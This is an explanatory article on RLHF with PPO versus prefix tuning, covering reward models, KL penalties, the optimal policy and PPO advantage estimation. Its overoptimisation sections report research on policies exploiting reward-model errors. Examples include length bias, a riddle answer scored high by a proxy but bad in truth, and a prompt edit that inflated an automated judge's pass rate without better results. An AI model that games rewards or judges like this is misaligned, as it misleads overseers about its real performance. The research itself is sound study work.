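# Full-model RLHF with PPO compared with training a prefix on a frozen language model

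## Background: a language model's weights, its context and two ways to change its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers can change its behaviour, for example to make it follow instructions, by adjusting the numbers inside the network, called weights, or by changing the context, which is what the network uses as input for each prediction. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses an algorithm called PPO to adjust every weight so that the model's answers score higher on a learned estimate of human preference. Prefix tuning leaves the weights unchanged and places a short sequence of trained vectors (lists of numbers) ahead of the input.

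### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. For the text "So long and thanks for", an illustrative model in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 draws.

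Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its own actions. In this field, a policy is anything that chooses actions with certain probabilities, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens.

A weight, or parameter, is one of the numbers that the network uses in its arithmetic. (Strictly, the ones it adds instead of multiplying by are called "biases".) Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed while people use the model.

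### Inside one transformer layer

Most language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early paper on RLHF, used the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, which has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector of 1,280 numbers, the token's embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vector passed from layer to layer at each position is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

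A layer makes two additions to the sum. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a previous draft of the textbook, set out the calculation in full. The layer multiplies the vector x at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

To update position i, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and divides by the square root of the key's length d:

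score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

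Suppose the query at some position scores 2, 1 and 0 against three keys. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2. Because the attention weights must sum to one, adding another key with a nonzero weight would reduce the weights on the other three.

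Training sets the model's weights, which include the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, but the model computes attention weights afresh for every input. A real layer runs several of these attention calculations in parallel. Each is called a head (this GPT-2 has 20 per layer) and has its own three matrices, and a fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs.

The second addition comes from the feed-forward part. It multiplies the running sum at each position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It handles each position separately, so attention is the only part of the layer where one token can affect the calculation at another. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into the next-token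 distribution.

Most of the model's 774 million weights are in its 36 layers. If the feed-forward part of each layer is four times as wide inside as the residual stream, as it was in the original transformer, a layer has four attention matrices of 1,280 by 1,280 and two feed-forward matrices of 1,280 by 5,120. That makes about 19.7 million weights per layer, two thirds of them in the feed-forward part, and about 708 million across all the layers. The embedding table adds about 64 million. Full fine-tuning is further training that can change all of these weights, whereas training a prefix changes none of them.

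### Two routes to different behaviour

Whatever enters this calculation and is not a weight comes from the context, meaning the tokens the model has been given and those it has already produced. The next-token distribution is a function of these two inputs:

p(next token) = f(weights, context)

If the weights and the context are fixed, the distribution over the next token is fixed too, and only the sampled token varies. Changing either the weights or the context can change the distribution. In the textbook example, "the" has a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Adding "all" to the context raises the probability of "the" to 0.77 without changing the weights.

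Ordinary prompting changes a model's behaviour through its context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate vectors), so whatever the model learned from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A change to the weights applies to every later input.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which introduced the method, starts from the observation that a suitable context can steer a language model without changing its weights. For example, putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" much more probable. In preliminary tests, however, written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed on GPT-2 and on BART, another pretrained model, and worked only on the much larger GPT-3. That failure is dated, since developers have now trained models specifically to follow instructions, but the reason for it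 still holds. A context can affect the output only through what the existing weights compute from it.

Changing the weights requires a rule for which way to move each one. The rule starts from a loss, a number that is lower when the output is better. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and the text continued with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each training step moves every weight a small amount in the direction opposite to its slope.

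The slopes are simplest at the output. The slope for each token's final score is the token's probability, or that probability minus one if the token was the right one. That gives −0.56 for "all", and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other three. A step against these slopes raises the score of "all" and lowers the rest. The chain rule of calculus is then used to work back through the layers and find the slope for every weight.

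Pretraining repeats this over a very large amount of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. The resulting model predicts text well but often fails to follow requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which an early GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on a smaller collection of instructions and good responses. It uses the same kind of loss but counts only the tokens of the response.

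A frozen weight takes part in the calculation, but training never updates it. Gradients can still pass back through frozen layers to trainable values in front of them, so a prefix can be trained without changing the model.

### RLHF and prefix tuning in outline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave RLHF the three-stage form that most people now learn. In the first stage, they ran SFT on GPT-3, using answers that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labelers ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. In the third, which used no new human labels, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores.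 A deduction from the score, called the KL penalty, discouraged drift from the model that this stage started with. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and dates the name "RLHF" to about a decade later. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to large pretrained language models in 2019, at about the same time as a separate group working on summarization. Ziegler's group treated GPT-2 as the policy, trained a reward model on human choices among four continuations, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. Labelers preferred continuations from a model tuned with 5,000 such choices to the original model's in 86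 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the requested style. SFT was not yet a fixed first stage, and most of the summarization runs went straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning.

Practice has also changed since 2022. Jurafsky and Martin now list four stages of training, the last of which is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats PPO as one of several training algorithms.

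Searching for a better prompt is hard because words are discrete, so gradients cannot adjust them in small steps. Li and Liang instead trained a prefix, a short sequence of vectors that need not correspond to words. They placed it before the input, where later tokens could attend to the vectors as if they were "virtual tokens", and used gradients to adjust the vectors while the language model stayed frozen. One of their tasks was to turn a small table ("name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop") into a sentence ("Starbucks serves coffee."). The prefix for such a task held about 250,000 numbers, and with roughly 0.1 per cent as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, it performed about as well.

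### Which parameters, and what signal

RLHF with PPO and Li and Liang's prefix tuning differ in which parameters training may change and, separately, in what signal training uses to change them. PPO changes all the model's weights and learns from a reward, while prefix tuning changes only the prefix and, in its original form, learned from example answers.

The mathematics keeps the two apart. Lambert writes the basic update of reinforcement learning on a language model as

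Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇_θ log π(token | context)

where π is the policy. The gradient term gives the direction, in the space of the parameters θ, that makes a token more likely, and Ψ is a number for how good the outcome was. If Ψ is negative, the update makes the token less likely. SFT fits the same form: a person wrote the tokens, and Ψ is 1 for all of them. In reinforcement learning the model sampled the tokens itself, and Ψ depends on the reward. So the signal determines Ψ and the origin of the tokens, while θ can stand for every weight in the model or for a few prefix vectors. Neither choice forces the other.

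Experiments have varied the training signal and the choice of trained parameters separately. Ziegler and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 to summarize news articles, once from reference summaries and once from human preferences. The supervised model began its summary with the article's first three words in 9.4 per cent of cases, and the reinforcement-trained model did so in 77.6 per cent. Both runs trained every weight, so the difference came from the signal. Li and Liang kept the supervised signal and varied which parameters they trained. On a news summarization test, full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. A prefix with 2 per cent as many parameters scored 36.05, and one with 0.1 per cent scored 35.05. Because the two experiments measured different things, we cannot tell from them which choice matters more in general.

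| Parameters that training may change | Supervised signal: example answers | Reinforcement signal: a reward for the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | Full supervised fine-tuning, the first stage in Ouyang and colleagues | Classic RLHF with PPO, the third stage in Ouyang and colleagues |
| A prefix only, on a frozen model | Prefix tuning as in Li and Liang | A prefix trained by reward |

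The usual comparison runs diagonally across this table, from the top right to the bottom left. If a model trained with PPO behaves differently from one with a tuned prefix, the cause may be training every weight, using a reward, or both. Separating these causes requires a comparison within one row or one column.

### Two meanings of "prefix"

"Prefix" has two meanings in the literature. In much writing on language models, it means ordinary text that comes before other text. Jurafsky and Martin use it for everything the model has to continue, including tokens it has just generated, and Ziegler and colleagues use it for the label "Article:" that they put before each news story. In Li and Liang's prefix tuning, it means trained vectors that correspond to no real tokens. The distinction matters most when researchers train a small policy to write opening words for a frozen model. Those words are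 a text prefix, because the frozen model handles them like any other tokens. They must be sequences of tokens from its vocabulary, a restriction that doesn't apply to the vectors in prefix tuning.

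## What RLHF maximises: a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model

RLHF trains a policy to maximise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. In theory, this objective has an exact solution, which is the target of training whichever weights a developer trains.

### From comparisons to a score

Labelers usually compare two answers to the same prompt instead of grading each one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

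P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

The reward model that produces these scores is usually a language model with a different last step. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a model that had already been through SFT on summaries of Reddit posts. They added a new output layer that gives one number for a post and its summary. They then trained the network on human choices with this loss for each comparison:

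loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This has the same form as the pretraining loss, with the person's choice in place of the next token.

Suppose the model scores the chosen summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The slope of the loss is −0.31 for the chosen score and +0.31 for the rejected one, so a training step raises the first and lowers the second. If the scores move to 1.5 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. If the person had chosen the other summary, the original scores would have given a loss of 1.17 and slopes of ±0.69, more than twice as large. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly change it.

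The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The formula also allows only one score per answer. If half the labelers prefer a short answer and half a long one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, and the training signal no longer reflects the disagreement.

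### How well early reward models predicted people

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested two early reward models on summaries of news articles, which they had not used in training. The model with 1.3 billion weights agreed with the labeler 62.4 per cent of the time and the one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two labelers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time. The larger model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would, partly because labelers often disagreed.

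The reward model was also biased against shorter summaries. The researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the larger model scored it higher in only 62.6 per cent of cases, while other people preferred it in 76.4 per cent.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, all from open conversation. They later added comparisons between answers from better models. Their final reward model was least accurate on answers from models that had been through RLHF, where it predicted 67 per cent of choices. It predicted 70 per cent for answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of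 several samples, and 74 per cent for answers from the earliest models.

One test pair shows how such a model can fail. The better reply admitted to not knowing how US presidential elections work, while the worse one explained them fluently but got several figures wrong. The reward models scored the worse reply much higher. Researchers had written both replies by hand, so the pair may have been unlike anything in the training data.

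### The penalty for drift

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x, with π as the policy and π_ref as the frozen reference model, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum covers all possible answers y. It averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, weighted by the answer's probability under the policy. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

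For example, suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.01 and another answer with probability 0.99, and the policy gives them with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. The ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's are 60 and 0.404, and their logarithms are 4.09 and −0.91. The divergence is 0.60 × 4.09 − 0.40 × 0.91, or about 2.09 nats.

The penalty discourages unfamiliar answers much more strongly than it discourages a loss of variety. A policy that drops half of the reference model's answers (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model would give once in a million times has a divergence of about 13.8 nats.

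The full objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of drift costs. In practice, the software subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled answer, which on average comes to the same thing, and PPO implementations spread this deduction over the tokens.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Its importance varies. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary, and they set β to only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

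### The policy that maximises the objective

The best possible policy has a simple formula. Take a single prompt, so that x can be left out, and write the objective as one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now consider this candidate:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,  where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Z is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

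J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

The formula is easiest to use as a rule about odds. For any two answers A and B,

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

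The ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward stays as it was in the starting model, however much the policy as a whole changes. If one answer has a higher reward, the ratio shifts in its favour by a factor that depends on the difference in reward and on β.

The good answer starts with a probability of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. If its reward is 1 and the reward for everything else is 0, a β of 0.2 multiplies those odds by e^5, or about 148. The odds become 148 to 99, and the probability rises to about 0.60. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,026, and the probability rises to about 0.996.

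| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of the good answer | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

At β = 0.2, the optimal policy still gives the bad answer 40 per cent of the time, because giving the good answer more often would raise the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always gave the good answer would have a reward of 1, but its divergence from the starting model would be ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Multiplying that by β gives a penalty of 0.92, which leaves a total of 0.08. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.42, which leaves 0.18.

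The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β and to errors in the reward. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 squares the factor on the odds. If the reward model overrates a poor answer by one point, the optimum at β = 0.2 multiplies that answer's odds by 148, just as it would if the extra point were deserved.

### Rare answers and reachable policies

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. A policy that gave that answer a positive probability would have infinite divergence from the reference model.

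However, exact zeros rarely occur in a language model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a softmax over finite scores gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability, although it may be too small for the sequence to turn up in practice. If the good answer started at one in a billion, the optimum with β at 0.1 would raise it only to about 2 in 100,000. Training rewards answers that the policy has sampled, so it can't reward a complete answer that never turns up. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can add an ability.

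The maximum ranges over every possible distribution of answers, separately for each prompt, without reference to model weights. A real policy has to use one setting of its parameters for all prompts. Full fine-tuning can reach any setting of the model's weights, while prefix training can reach only the behaviours that the frozen model produces with some prefix in front of the input.

The last expression for J holds for both kinds of policy. Since its first term is fixed, the best policy within any restricted set is the one with the smallest divergence from π*, averaged over prompts. A prefix trained on this objective thus has the same target as a fully trained model, though the two may differ in how close they can get to it. How close each gets depends on the network and also on the training algorithm, because, as Wahi notes, training may not find a policy even if some parameter setting could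 represent it.

### Reward grows with the square root of the drift

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of a training run, the learned reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues' explanation applies to small changes in the policy. A change of size δ raises the reward in proportion to δ, because nobody had optimised the starting model for this reward and some direction usually improves it. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to δ². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL. Bai and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that most of RLHF stays within the range of small changes. They speculated that the pattern might mark the difference between selecting from a model's existing behaviours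 and teaching it something new.

The learned reward may differ from what people want. To check for this, one experiment split the human preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained the policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. The gap shows that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The test can't detect errors that both models share, so it probably understates the problem.

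### When the learned score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and having human labelers compare the summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation, then got worse as optimisation increased. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were opposite to the labelers' preferences.

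The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights in each proxy. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

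The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves well:

PPO: gold score = d (a − b log d)

Best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. The constants a and b (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient) depend on the method and the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the PPO curve peaks at a gold score of 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4 nats. It falls back to zero at about 55 nats, although the proxy score may have risen throughout.

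Under PPO, larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, which makes the peak higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

A riddle from their best-of-n runs shows what exploiting a proxy looks like: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (With 30,000 samples the gold score was high again, for an answer about potholes. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.)

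Gao and colleagues distinguish two main ways a proxy can mislead. In the first, the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, so choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. Noise of this kind makes the true score grow more slowly than expected but never makes it fall. They attribute falls mostly to the second way, in which answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

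In their experiments, the KL penalty slowed the drift from the starting model, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings, and theory suggests that it also depends on the kind of error in the learned reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to its starting point can prevent this kind of exploitation when the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the starting policy's behaviour. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result that a KL penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare answers receive enormous undeserved scores. A policy can then gain a lot of learned reward by giving those answers a small probability,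 while diverging little from the starting model. As a remedy, the 2025 paper proposes using a Bradley-Terry probability as the reward, which can never exceed 1.

### Where the problem stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not solved overoptimisation, but they now know more about what reduces it. One approach is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a gold reward model and found less overoptimisation in each round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and retraining did not eliminate the problem.

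Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true improvement a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model, where the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they proved that

true gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data, the gain is at most 2 standard deviations when K is 2 nats and at most 4 when K is 8 nats, so the limit again grows with the square root of K. With limited data, increasing K stops helping at some point.

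They tested how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold reward model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward reached closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. Either way, the reward rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting samples according to the closed-form optimum, and did not train policies with PPO.

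Many reward models are now language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after some reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges for creative writing and used them to train policies by online DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected answers sampled from the current policy. A separate 32-billion-weight judge provided the gold ratings on the Elo scale. One 4-billion-weight policy, trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, rose to 803 but had fallen to 501 by the end of the run.

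More accurate judges did not reliably train better policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate run, a judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3 per cent. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is tentative because the gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, and a check with another judge was inconclusive.

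In the same experiments, the smallest value of β tested gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 against 357 for the largest, so a strong penalty can also stop a policy well short of its peak. A high gold rating did not prevent a collapse in variety. In one of the settings where the verdict-only judge did better, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line.

### Whether training fewer parameters limits the problem

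Training only a prefix or a small adapter might limit the policy's ability to exploit a reward model's errors. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly indirect.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) suggested in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* that LoRA itself limits drift, because it leaves most of the model unchanged. They ran PPO on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model using LoRA, which freezes the chosen weight matrices and trains a small low-rank matrix added to each. This trained about 0.2 per cent as many parameters as the full model has. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5 per cent of the time with a KL penalty and 48.2 per cent of the time without one.

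They could not test this idea properly because they lacked the hardware to train the full model with and without the penalty. It is just as possible that the penalty made little difference over a run of 100 steps, whichever weights they trained. Bai and colleagues suspected their own penalty was unnecessary. A direct test would train one model twice against the same reward model, once in full and once through an adapter or prefix, and track both runs with a gold score.

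*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) takes the opposite view, warning that parameter-efficient methods can be prone to overfitting and reward hacking. This warning appears in its discussion of future work and is not a measured result. In its experiments, RLHF with LoRA performed about as well as standard RLHF.

Comparisons between smaller and larger models are only loosely relevant, because they vary the size of the whole model rather than the share of it that training can change. Their results also conflict. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence. Under a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that the 8-billion-weight policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-weight policy around step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best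 at the end. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), smaller models and tighter KL budgets lead a policy to rely more on simple features such as length.

Wahi's theoretical analysis suggests why no general rule has emerged. If one set of policies contains another, the worst possible gap between learned and true reward is at least as large in the bigger set. But what happens in a particular run depends on where the reward model's errors lie. Wahi works this out for an imaginary model with five possible outputs and two faulty reward models:

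| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true quality starts at about 0.31. One policy can take any distribution, so it follows the closed-form optimum. The other, a rough stand-in for a prompt, can only shift probability up or down the list in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount.

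Reward model A overrates the rare outputs d and e. As β shrinks, the free policy improves to about 0.67 and then declines to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The restricted policy cannot concentrate as much on d and e, so it ends higher, at 0.60.

Reward model B overrates output a, which is the worst output and already the most common. The restricted policy can easily produce more of it, and the true quality of that policy's outputs falls to 0.04. The free policy also does badly, with a true quality of about 0.09 at β = 0.05. A restriction protects only against reward errors on outputs the policy can't reach, so it doesn't help when the reward model overrates outputs close to the starting model's usual behaviour.

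Freezing the weights does not prevent reward hacking either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which the system only selected among a fixed model's answers, yet true reward fell as the number of samples grew. Wahi also describes a deployed system in which a prompt edit raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The edit had introduced vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved.

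## How PPO updates every weight of the model, step by step

In classic RLHF, the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm changes the model's weights to raise the reward minus the KL penalty. In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software estimates whether each token was better or worse than expected. A few gradient steps then make the better tokens more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then answers a new batch.

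*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Some of the robot policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. A language model can be millions of times larger, but PPO trains it with the same loop.

### Four networks, two of them frozen

PPO on a language model normally involves four networks:

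| Network | What it computes | Starting point | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for every possible next token | The SFT model | Trained |
| Value model | At each token, the reward still to come | Usually the reward model | Trained |
| Reference model | The starting model's probabilities for the same tokens | The SFT model | Frozen |
| Reward model | One score for the finished answer | Training on human comparisons | Frozen |

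In classic RLHF, the policy that generates the text users read has no frozen weights. The frozen networks are separate models used only in training. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the reward model supplies the score. In prefix tuning, the frozen base model itself generates the text users read.

The four networks can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value model with 6 billion weights each, even when the policy had 175 billion.

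### A reward for every token

PPO treats an answer as a series of decisions, one per token. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so the software gives that score to the last token. The KL penalty applies to every token. The reward for token t is therefore

r_t = −β log [π(token t) / π_ref(token t)],  plus the score if t is the last token

Suppose an answer has three tokens and a final score of 1.0, and β is 0.1. Suppose also that the log ratios of the policy's token probabilities to the reference model's are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The first token's reward is then −0.02, the second's is 0.01, and the third's, which includes the final score, is 1.0 − 0.03 = 0.97.

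The second token receives a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. On average, such bonuses cannot exceed the deductions, because the average log-ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

### Values and advantages

The rewards do not show which tokens deserve credit for the final score, because the last token receives nearly all of the reward even though it may be only a full stop after two well-chosen words. The value model helps to spread the credit by predicting, at each position, the total reward still to come. A token that raises this prediction has probably improved the answer.

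Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.8 before the third. The prediction error at each token is

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

where V is the prediction and γ is a discount on later rewards. RLHF normally sets γ to 1, meaning no discount, because what matters is the whole answer. After the last token there is no reward left to come, so the next value is zero. The three errors are −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08, then 0.01 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.21, and 0.97 − 0.8 = 0.17.

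The advantage of a token combines its own error with the errors that follow. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed this sum:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

RLHF usually uses λ = 0.95. Working backwards, we get 0.17 for the third advantage, 0.21 + 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 0.372 for the second, and 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.372 ≈ 0.433 for the first.

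| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Value | Prediction error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.433 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.170 |

λ trades noise against bias. With λ at 1, the first token's advantage would be 0.46, which is the total reward of 0.96 minus the predicted 0.5. This estimate gives the right gradient on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later token. With λ at 0, the advantage would be 0.08. That estimate is much less noisy because it covers only one token, but it is biased if the value model is inaccurate.

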